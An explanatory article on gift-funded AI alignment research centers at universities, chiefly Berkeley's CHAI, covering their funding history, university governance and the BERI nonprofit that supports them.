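# Philanthropically funded AI alignment centers inside universities

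## What a gift-funded alignment center is

A gift-funded alignment center is a university research unit, started with a large, multi-year gift from a donor, that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe and under human control. The best known is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which opened in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Few such centers exist. Oxford has lost two related institutes since 2024, but at least three newer centers or initiatives now operate at American universities, one of them with a gift more than five times the size of CHAI's first.

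Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want. Designers have to give the system a goal in some form, and that goal is seldom quite what they meant. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, gave the example of social media, where the software that picks posts and videos for about half the people on the planet has a fixed objective, such as keeping users "engaged". Russell argued that pursuing this objective has driven people toward extremes. A more capable system with an equally crude objective could do much more damage. Some researchers work on the problem technically, using mathematics or experiments on AI models. Others work on philosophy and policy questions, such as whose values a machine should serve and what governments should require. University centers do both kinds of work, often under similar names, so it is easy to mistakenly compare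 centers that have little in common.

### How a university normally pays for research

Most computer science research happens in groups built around one professor. The university hires the professor on the tenure track, which leads to permanent employment, and usually pays for little beyond a salary for teaching and research. The money for doctoral students, postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate in temporary posts) and computers comes from project grants that the professor must win from government agencies, companies or foundations. Each application describes the planned work. If it succeeds, the university signs the agreement, keeps a percentage for overheads, and names the professor as principal investigator, the person who leads the project and is responsible for its spending. When the grant runs out a few years later, the professor has to find another or the group shrinks.

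A group like this, with one professor and no center around it, is a department group. Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley is an example. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, recommended $2,587,634 over three years for the lab to buy computing power. That is a big award for one lab. Coefficient Giving made a more typical award of $412,500 over two years to a team under two professors at the University of Waterloo (*Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research outside the big AI companies, usually gives a single project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today (2026).

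Senior professors also piece together research money from several sources. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was still doing so in 2016. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, lists about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies; about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Russell had already committed most of this money or was about to. An application to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million was pending, but competition was stiff and a decision was months away.

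### What a center changes

A center has its own name, director and budget. It usually cannot appoint professors or award degrees, so it needs a host, meaning the department, faculty or university that houses it and controls its contracts and accounts. CHAI's host is UC Berkeley. In CHAI's *Our People*, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist on its faculty, advises prospective doctoral students to apply to Berkeley and mention her name in the application, because the university admits them. The host usually appoints the center's professors too. Vincent Conitzer, who studies AI and game theory, moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon in 2022 to lead the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, his main appointment was in the Computer Science Department, which is therefore FOCAL's host.

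A center can employ people whom a department group would struggle to pay for. CHAI lists an executive director, a research engineer with two decades in the software industry, and a policy fellow with a doctorate in political science. Any of the three would be hard to include in a proposal for a two-year project on, say, reward learning.

These centers are normally funded by gifts, which support a broad purpose without the deliverables that a sponsored research grant specifies. FOCAL started with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder based in Basel, and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation in London. The stated purpose was research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and the purpose of a gift is rarely more specific than that. A director with a gift can drop a topic for a better one in the third year, while a principal investigator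 with a sponsored grant would have to ask the funder first.

Funders and recipients do not use "gift" and "grant" consistently. Open Philanthropy calls its 2016 award to CHAI a grant, while Russell describes CHAI's main support as gifts from organizations and individuals. Department groups also receive gifts. Open Philanthropy uses that word for the $775,000 it gave to the InterACT Laboratory, led by the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan, who is also a CHAI professor. Receiving gifts therefore does not make a group a center, and a funder's label is a poor guide to the terms attached to the money.

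A center gift is also not always large once the professors divide it. CHAI's first award was $5,555,550 over five years, and the announcement named Russell and seven other professors at three universities. Split equally, that would be about $139,000 per professor per year, compared with roughly $103,000 for each of the two professors on the Waterloo grant. The actual shares were surely unequal, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the advantage of a center gift lies less in the amount per professor than in five years of security and the freedom to spend on things that aren't part of any one professor's project.

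Several professors at a center can share the title "principal investigator." Russell led CHAI, and Open Philanthropy described the other seven of its eight professors as co-principal investigators and collaborators. They included the Berkeley roboticists Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist then at Berkeley.

The main alternative outside the university is an independent nonprofit, with its own board, payroll and charitable status. One example is Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient Giving also funds university centers and department groups, so a researcher who leaves a center for a nonprofit changes employer and rules but may well keep the same donor.

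### The main centers

The table covers the centers that usually come up in discussions of academic AI safety, along with newer ones. The last column separates technical alignment research from work that is mainly philosophy or policy. A dash means no figure.

| Center | Host | Start | Main funder | First gift | Status in late 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | UC Berkeley | 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5.56 million over five years | Open | Technical alignment |
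| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) | Carnegie Mellon | 2022 | Center for Emerging Risk Research | $3 million, plus $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation | Open | Technical, mostly theory |
| Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI) | Carnegie Mellon | By 2026 | Coefficient Giving | — | Open | Technical theory and philosophy |
| AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI) | University of Texas at Austin | By 2025 | Coefficient Giving | — | Open, as a two-year effort | Mixed |
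| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research | Binghamton University | 2026 | Donors led by Tom Secunda, and New York State | $30 million | Launched in November 2026 | Technical; alignment is one topic of several |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | James Martin at first, later Open Philanthropy | — | Closed 2024 | Mainly philosophy and policy, some technical work |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2017–18 | Open Philanthropy | — | Closed 2025 | Philosophy and economics |
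| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | Jaan Tallinn at first, then several foundations | — | Open | Mainly policy and risk studies |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million | Open | Mainly philosophy, ethics and policy |

Only the technical centers compare directly with CHAI. An institute of philosophers needs little computing power, and AI companies compete far less for its staff. Its publications also go to different journals and take longer. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes are therefore a poor guide to how much alignment research a given sum will buy, but they are still useful for learning how a university treats a center it hosts, or what happens when a donor leaves.

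The distinction is not entirely clear. The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge has a program on kinds of intelligence, and in 2019 it ran a contest that gave AI systems tests designed for animals. The Centre also has a branch at Berkeley, which probably explains the Leverhulme money in Russell's 2016 accounts.

FOCAL is the center in the table most like CHAI, but it is much smaller. It has one professor in charge and one host department, so it looks much like a department group with a name and a gift. The Cooperative AI Foundation dates its contribution from 2021 to 2025, so that part of the founding money should now be spent, but the lab seems to be still operating. In the slides for a recent talk, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer gives two affiliations, FOCAL and the newer CoRe Safe AI.

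CoRe Safe AI wants to develop theory that takes account of current AI models and anticipates later ones. Early AI safety theory dealt with abstract agents that did not exist yet, but researchers can now experiment on real language models. The center's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* welcomes this change but warns that attention to today's systems alone could leave the field unready for later ones. The center is small and still growing, with a postdoc position advertised in *Connect*.

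The Texas initiative, AHOI, is even looser. UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists thirteen faculty members, including three in computer science, four wholly or partly in philosophy, and others in linguistics, economics and journalism. UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* announced its Coefficient Giving award in November 2025. UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Edge* describes the aim of Brad Knox, a computer scientist and one of AHOI's leaders, to bring academic researchers together with the AI safety movement that grew up around effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The same article gives the award's term as two years. That is shorter than a doctorate, so AHOI can hold talks and start collaborations but can hardly promise to fund a student through the whole degree.

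Binghamton's $30 million founding gift is by far the largest of any American center's, but Binghamton has the weakest claim to be an alignment center. The gift is also the largest academic gift in the university's history, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), and the State University of New York added $25 million for research. The center has no research record yet. It plans a network of more than 80 scientists who will stay at their home institutions, and its two interim directors are from Cornell Tech and Columbia. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) lists alignment alongside hardware security, formal verification, biosecurity and the use of AI in science, and the center will also test advanced models and supply evidence for state policy. Its directors will probably have less freedom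 than Russell had in 2016, because the center has public money, a public mission and politicians watching it.

That leaves only a lab about four years old and some barely started projects to compare with CHAI in Berkeley, so any general claim about technical alignment centers is mostly about CHAI.

### CHAI's structure and size

CHAI is based in Berkeley AI Research, the university's large AI lab, and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also runs strategic outreach for the lab. CHAI has branches at the University of Michigan and at Cornell, where its professors keep their own posts and students. In September 2020, four years after CHAI began, Russell counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate students and postdocs (roughly 25 of them doctoral students) and a staff of 5, as well as many undergraduates and interns. So most of the full-time researchers were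 students working toward degrees at Berkeley or a partner university.

Its current size is harder to determine because its list of members is partly out of date. CHAI lists 10 faculty members, 3 staff, 6 researchers and 7 research fellows, most of them postdocs, as well as doctoral students. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo's entry still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, and one research fellow's biography describes a post at UC San Diego. Some of these people have probably left or have only a loose connection to the center, so the figures are better read as upper limits for those groups. The core faculty has changed little since 2016, though additions include Pierson and Serina Chang, both assistant professors at Berkeley. Half of the ten faculty are based elsewhere, at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. One of the three staff, Russell's assistant, is on the payroll of a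 separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

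## How the founding gift is decided, sized and renewed

CHAI's founding gift came about two and a half years after the funder's first recorded talk with Stuart Russell. On February 28, 2014, Russell spoke with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began as an in-house project, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell thought the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to develop one. He expected that publishing the framework and getting some useful results would take a few more years. DARPA or the National Science Foundation (NSF) might then pay for a full program, but he thought earlier government funding was unlikely, though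 conceivable.

That left a gap of several years that a private donor could fill, but the notes contain no proposal for a center. They also show that Russell expected little interest from colleagues. Russell had run a workshop on the long-term effects of AI in the late 1990s and come away thinking that most people in the field did not care about the question. Some researchers took any talk of risk as an attack on AI itself.

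Open Philanthropy discussed supporting Russell's work several times over the following years. In 2016 it made AI risk a major priority, began more concrete talks about a center at Berkeley, and made the award that August. It describes reaching the decision through a series of conversations with one professor rather than a competition between universities.

### The case for the 2016 award

Open Philanthropy thought a center would help build the field of AI safety in three ways. Curious researchers could more easily learn about the subject and perhaps move into it. Researchers who already worked on safety could spend more time on it and do better work. And a well-funded center at a major university would help make safety a normal part of AI and machine learning, addressing the problem Russell had described in 2014.

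The other half of the case for the gift was Russell. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and it thought Russell communicated well and had a good reputation in the field. It seems unlikely that Berkeley would have received the same gift without him.

None of these reasons depends on a particular research result. The funder listed topics that the center "may focus on," such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by observing them. Another was how to give a machine goals that involve loosely defined words like "health" or "death." But the published terms did not commit the center to finishing work on any of these topics.

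Open Philanthropy's public case for funding CHAI is probably more favorable than its private one. Berkeley staff reviewed the CHAI page before Open Philanthropy published it. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that the funder's internal write-ups usually include reservations and uncertainties, but the CHAI page has very few.

### How much, and how much was missing

The award of $5,555,550 over five years averages about $1.1 million a year. The amount may be a round $5 million plus a university charge, since a 10 percent deduction would leave almost exactly $5 million, but that is a guess. Russell had estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. If Berkeley spent the gift evenly, it covered between 56 and 74 percent of the first-year budget. At $7 million a year, the entire gift would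 have lasted less than ten months.

Russell therefore had enough to open a center but still had to raise money for it. His existing research money was mostly committed, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give the center a substantial sum in the near future. The planned growth depended on finding new donors or on Open Philanthropy giving more later.

One possible source was Russell's pending application to the NSF, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result. This seems sensible given the amounts involved. The NSF would have spread its money over ten years, so even a successful application would have added only $0.7 million to $1 million a year, enough to bring the center up to Russell's first-year budget but far short of $7 million. Waiting would also have delayed the center, because Russell did not plan to announce one without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy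 also believed having long-term support in place would make recruiting easier.

### The forecast

Open Philanthropy began attaching numerical forecasts to its grants in early 2016 as an experiment, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. For CHAI, it recorded a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good.

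Both conditions had to hold. The reputation condition was fairly easy to meet, since one adviser was enough. The spending condition was harder, because the gift supplied $1.1 million a year and the center needed about $0.9 million more from other sources. Open Philanthropy made the award even though it thought, in effect, that CHAI was as likely as not to fall short on money, reputation or both.

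Open Philanthropy has not published a score for this forecast. It usually scores a grant's forecasts when the grant comes up for renewal, which for CHAI would have been around the end of 2020. Prieto reports that the whole organization had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to score and 743 had been judged true or false. The CHAI forecast could be among the 743, or among the several hundred that staff had not yet scored or had marked "not assessed."

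On the spending condition, CHAI had probably reached $2 million a year by August 2018 or was close to it. Its budget for 2019 was around $3 million, though that is only indirect evidence of what it was spending in August 2018. At the end of 2018 it had funding for roughly two years of expenses, counting money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The only public evidence on reputation is that the funder later renewed, which it is unlikely to have done if its advisers thought badly of the center.

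An official score would be weaker evidence of the funder's judgment than it might seem. Open Philanthropy measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The CHAI forecast was 50 percent, so the gap is 0.5 and the score is 0.25 whether or not it comes true. The organization's average in 2022 was 0.217, a little better than forecasting 50 percent every time. Prieto also warns that forecasters usually score their own predictions and might settle unclear cases generously. A phrase like "reasonably good reputation" is vague enough to allow that.

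### The supplement and the renewal

CHAI has received three direct awards from Open Philanthropy, worth $17.7 million together.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Average per year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | $1.11 million | Launch the center |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years | $0.10 million | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | $2.39 million | Expand research and student training |

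The 2019 award, which Open Philanthropy describes as a supplement to the first, raised its yearly support for the center by only about 9 percent. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the award to November in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. A separate Open Philanthropy grant gave the nonprofit BERI a larger sum, $705,000, for work with CHAI.

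The renewal more than doubled the yearly amount, but the new amount was still only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had once hoped to spend. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the award date as January 2021, about seven months before the first five years were up. This timing is important for a center with many doctoral students, because a student who started in September 2020 would otherwise have begun a degree of about five years with less than a year of core funding left.

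Open Philanthropy published much less about this decision than about the first. On its page, it names the investigator, Nick Beckstead, and says in one sentence that the longer commitment and larger sum would let CHAI expand its research and student training. The page includes no assessment of the first five years, no forecast and no explanation of the amount. An assessment would have been useful, because by 2021 the funder had a track record to judge, while in 2016 it had mainly Russell's reputation and a plan. There is almost nothing in the public record about what a center must achieve to get its gift doubled.

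Open Philanthropy also updated the amount after the award, in April 2024, without giving the earlier figure. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put the funder's total support for CHAI at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. Subtracting the first two awards leaves about $11.4 million for the original renewal, so the update probably added around $0.6 million. A funder can evidently add to a center's gift partway through without making a new award.

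### After January 2026

The five-year renewal ended around January 2026. Neither CHAI nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has announced a third core award.

That doesn't show that the funder has stopped giving. Foundations often publish awards months after making them, and a center can keep spending money from an earlier gift. CHAI may also have found other donors. The center is still open, but outsiders can't tell whether it has enough money for one more year or for five.

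Coefficient Giving has continued to support people at Berkeley in other ways. Its gift to Anca Dragan's lab dates from February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. It gave another $100,000 for a summer 2025 bootcamp at Berkeley on red-teaming, the practice of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and it has paid for CHAI's interns through BERI. These awards are too few to show that Coefficient Giving has moved from funding the center to funding particular labs and activities. Funding outside the center also isn't new, since Open Philanthropy was already paying for CHAI's work through BERI in 2017.

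### Do new centers build fields?

When Open Philanthropy made the 2016 award, it said that funding new academic centers was a very common part of philanthropists' successful attempts to build fields. It based this on unfinished research. Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member, announced the finished work eight months later in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017).

Muehlhauser (2017) concluded in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* that the obvious ways to build an academic field often work. These include centers, workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses and professorships.

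Bioethics is the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard text, and the main author of the Belmont Report, an influential document on research with human subjects, also worked there. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 percent did. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. CHAI's three awards total about the same before adjusting for inflation, but a dollar bought several times as much then.

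This is an impressive return, but the bioethicists had an unusual opportunity. American doctors' organizations had largely given up making authoritative statements on ethics just as heart transplants and research scandals created a demand for them. In Europe, where medical societies had kept that role, bioethicists had much less influence. And the Hastings Center, one of the two leading examples, is an independent institute rather than a university center.

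Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyze legal rules, is a closer match. Henry Manne, a law professor and persistent fundraiser, set up the first law-school center for the subject in Miami. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began funding programs and centers at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more universities got Olin-funded programs between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field in the second half of the decade, or more than $9 million in 2017 dollars.

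This is the kind of legitimacy that Open Philanthropy hoped CHAI would bring to AI safety. But Olin's money worked through rivalry between schools, which requires several centers. Alignment has had little of that rivalry because, ten years after CHAI opened, there are still only a handful of technical centers, most of them small or new. Manne also ran training seminars for professors and judges, and a fellowship program that placed 16 of its 33 fellows in academic jobs. Nobody knows how much the law and economics centers would have achieved without these programs.

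Muehlhauser's two examples of failure, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, give some support to the choice of Russell. Early advocates of both fields went to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by shutting them out. Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was much less likely to be shut out by AI researchers. Still, Muehlhauser says both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

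The larger weakness is how Muehlhauser found the cases. Many candidates came from published collections about the history of philanthropy, including a set linked from a post called "Philanthropy's Success Stories." Such collections are less likely to include donors whose centers achieved nothing. So the research shows that centers are common in fields that grew, but not how often a new center leads to growth, which a donor would need to know. Muehlhauser also acknowledges that the work on cases other than bioethics was quick and impressionistic, and that it is hard to know what would have happened without the money. The research is still reasonable evidence that a center is worth trying.

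### Does long, flexible funding produce better research?

The other argument for a gift like CHAI's is that researchers do better work when they have years of security and can change direction. The best-known test of this, from biology, is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

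HHMI appoints scientists for five years and lets them choose their projects. Its first review is fairly lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding to wind down. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and the funding stops if the renewal fails.

The difficulty is that HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would flatter it. Azoulay and colleagues therefore took 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers looked most like those of the HHMI group. Then they measured how much each group's output changed after the appointment date and took the difference:

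effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

By this measure, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and output of papers in the top 1 percent by citations by 96 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. More papers at both extremes is what one would expect if secure scientists take more risks. Their research also shifted toward newer topics.

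These effects are large, and the study design is about as good as possible without assigning appointments by lottery. HHMI may still have spotted promise that did not show up in publication records. The 96 percent figure also reflects the combined effect of prestige, generous funding, a long term and freedom, so a donor who copies only the five-year term should expect a smaller effect.

CHAI's gift differs from that package in ways that probably weaken the effect. HHMI puts a scientist on its own payroll and supports that scientist's lab. Open Philanthropy's first gift to CHAI was shared among eight professors, most of whom kept running their labs on ordinary project grants. Such a professor can let one student try an unusual idea but is unlikely to reorganize a whole lab around it. The doctoral students and postdocs funded entirely by the gift may have gained more freedom than the professors.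 The published terms of the two five-year awards include no guarantee of two years of wind-down money, so CHAI's people had less protection if the funder lost interest.

Computer science also changes faster than biology did in the 1990s. A fixed sum over five years protects a lab from grant cuts, but not from a jump in the cost of good research. Russell's team drew up its plans in 2016, before large language models existed, and experiments on such models need a lot of computing power. Open Philanthropy's later award to a single professor's group, Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, averages about $860,000 a year for computing alone, which is more than a third of the yearly amount in CHAI's renewal.

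## Who runs the center, and the nonprofit that works beside it

When Stuart Russell opened CHAI with $5.6 million in new funding, Berkeley kept the power to appoint professors, admit doctoral students and sign contracts for the university, as host universities normally do. The center's director chooses the research program and decides how to spend the gift, but the money is in a university account, so hiring and buying have to follow university procedures. CHAI has avoided some of those procedures with help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires and buys on behalf of university research groups.

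### What Berkeley keeps

The University of California, the ten-campus system that includes Berkeley, has two kinds of research center. An organized research unit is a formal part of the university and must pass periodic reviews. A less formal unit can also use the name "center" if the campus's chancellor approves after consulting the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty. According to the university's *Research Units*, the campus can first set conditions, such as reviews, progress reports and the appointment of a director.

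CHAI appears to be the less formal kind. UC Berkeley's July 2025 chart of campus research units includes the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing and the Space Sciences Laboratory, but not CHAI. CHAI might have trouble qualifying as a formal unit today, because a formal unit must involve at least two departments. Its two core psychologists, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, are now at Princeton. The five still at Berkeley are all computer scientists, though one, Serina Chang, has a joint appointment in computational precision health.

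Even with formal status, CHAI couldn't appoint professors. *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), set by the University of California's governing board, gives research units no budget for faculty positions and bars them from granting professorial titles. A unit can pay professors from the departments for the time they spend on its work. If Russell wants another alignment researcher on the Berkeley faculty, a department has to choose that person over candidates from other fields. Russell can argue for the appointment and offer to pay for the new professor's students, but the department and campus decide.

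The Academic Senate sets the conditions for admission and degrees, according to the University of California's *Internal University Administration*. A center's influence over admissions is therefore mostly indirect. Its professors, as members of their departments, can support applicants, and its money can make it easier to admit one more student.

Contracts are even further from the director's control. According to University of California guidance, an award for a sponsored project legally goes to the Regents because they are the corporation that runs the university. The president delegates the power to accept awards to the chancellors. They could once accept up to $5 million a year in direct costs for a project, but the University of California's *Delegation of Authority to Solicit and Accept or Execute Certain Extramural Grants* (2025) removed that limit. This makes little difference to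 CHAI, whose largest award averages less than half that amount a year. Each award still needs a legal and policy review, sometimes with help from risk managers and intellectual property staff, and a chancellor cannot agree to a nonstandard overhead rate without approval.

The same delegation excludes gifts, which the university handles under a separate policy. CHAI has relied heavily on gifts, and it held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, as Russell reported in 2023. A gift avoids the terms of a sponsored award, but the university's rules on hiring and purchasing still apply.

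A director may also need permission to ask for money. Before anyone submits a proposal with "Center" in its title, UC Merced (2023) expects approval from a dean or research unit director, the vice chancellor for research, the provost and the chancellor's office. If the deadline is short, written approval from the dean or unit director is enough to apply, but the others must approve before the center can open. Berkeley's procedure may differ, but a professor on any campus who negotiates alone with a donor risks promising a center that the university has not agreed to host.

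The host also controls space. UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit Procedures* require the campus to commit adequate space and funding when it creates a formal unit. The systemwide rules for less formal centers do not require this, so a center like CHAI probably has to negotiate for rooms with the lab or department around it.

Less formal centers are also easier to close. UC Santa Barbara's *Non-ORU Centers* allows the official who established a center to close it after its five-year review. The official doesn't have to consult the Academic Senate if the center opened without a Senate review. A host university can also restrict a center without closing it, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

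### Why a tenured director matters

The head of a formal research unit must be a tenured professor unless the university's president approves an exception. CHAI probably doesn't fall under this rule, but Russell would meet it easily. He formerly chaired Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department and holds an endowed professorship there.

Tenure gives a director some independence from the donor and the campus. Under University of California personnel policy, a professor who loses an administrative post such as a directorship keeps the faculty job. Russell could turn down a donor's request or argue with a dean and, at worst, lose the directorship. A director paid entirely from the gift would have much more to lose and would probably be more careful about disagreeing with the donor.

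Seniority also helps with decisions the center can't make itself, such as those about appointments, students and rooms. A former department chair knows who makes these decisions and can speak to those people as a colleague. CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, previously ran computer vision products at an Amazon subsidiary. That experience is useful for managing a center, but it doesn't give him a vote on department hiring.

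But a senior director is hard to replace. Open Philanthropy made its 2016 award largely because of Russell, but a donor has no formal role in choosing the next director of a University of California research unit. For a formal unit, the chancellor appoints the director after a nomination procedure agreed with the Academic Senate, according to *APM 241*, part of the university's academic personnel manual. If Berkeley applied the tenure rule to CHAI, the center would have few internal candidates. Of the other four core professors on campus, Chang and Emma Pierson are assistant professors, a rank below tenure. That leaves Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both run their own labs.

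### How BERI gets things done

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and part-time CHAI research scientist, founded BERI in 2017. Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Donors fund BERI's services, which are free to the research groups it accepts.

Suppose a doctoral student needs a software engineer for four months to scale up an experiment. Hiring through the university might mean creating a post, fitting it into a pay grade and advertising it, which could take longer than the job itself. So the professor asks BERI. If BERI agrees and has the money, it finds or approves an engineer, signs the contract and pays the wages. The engineer works with the student, and the center gets the finished software without adding anyone to Berkeley's payroll.

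Purchases work the same way. In a 2023 call for new groups, BERI offered to buy equipment, software and food, provide an Uber account for travel, and hire experts to support research. It described such help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels." Even for small expenses like lunch and taxi rides, reimbursement forms can take up a researcher's afternoon.

Open Philanthropy accepted this argument from the start. Its July 2017 grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, gives the funder's impression that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already helped CHAI with its website and events.

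The best evidence on how much time this saves is BERI's own anonymous survey. BERI sent it to 58 people from its 14 university collaborations in January 2022, and 28 replied. On average, they said that 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54 percent would have happened, but more slowly or with more work for the researcher. One respondent wrote that BERI simplified processes that were otherwise "incredibly painful or impossible." Only one of the 23 people who answered a question about harm said that BERI had made any of their projects slower or more difficult.

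These numbers probably overstate how much BERI helps. BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, half of them didn't reply, and anyone receiving a free service has a reason to praise it. The averages also give a person with one project the same weight as a person with twenty. Even so, the numbers would have to overstate the benefit several times over for BERI to look like a waste of the researchers' time. It is harder to say whether BERI is worth the donors' money, because the survey didn't measure how valuable the projects were or compare them with what they cost.

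### The grants behind BERI's work at CHAI

Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to BERI for work with CHAI, separate from the money it gave the center directly.

| Date | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time employees for CHAI, and some of BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of other support |
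| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time system administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Two years of stipends, software and computing for interns |

Together they come to just under $3 million, about a sixth of what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly. BERI's part in the research also grew. The 2017 grant was partly for the sort of help a good office manager might provide. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that by January 2019 the funder had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineers. Open Philanthropy described the November 2019 grant as including machine learning researchers, whom BERI would hire itself.

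The cluster is the most surprising item, since one might expect a leading research university to provide its own computers. Open Philanthropy gave BERI a grant to help set up an in-house cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire someone part-time to maintain them. The grant would cover about 16 months of the computing budget that the same funder later gave Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. BERI could get the machines more easily than CHAI could, but if the cluster is on campus, it still depends on the university for a room, electricity and cooling.

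The intern grant, which Open Philanthropy made after the cluster grant, paid for people who might otherwise have needed temporary university appointments. CHAI could choose the interns and supervise their research while BERI paid their stipends.

### BERI outside Berkeley

BERI has grown a great deal since that survey. By July 2023 it had provided more than $6 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. In January 2024 it was working with 37 university groups and had just increased its full-time core staff from one person to two.

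Funders now sometimes split their support between a university and BERI from the start. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative InterACT Lab*, BERI received $59,400 to support Dragan's lab while Berkeley received a gift for the same work. For a summer research program at the University of Chicago, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $380,800. About $245,000 of that went to the university, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago*, leaving roughly $136,000 for BERI. The split lets each side pay for what it handles best, so researchers don't find out mid-project that the university can't buy what they need.

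BERI's share of the funding is sometimes large enough to show that it does more than order equipment. In February 2024 it received $713,000 for work on AI standards and risk management, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, alongside a separate grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work.

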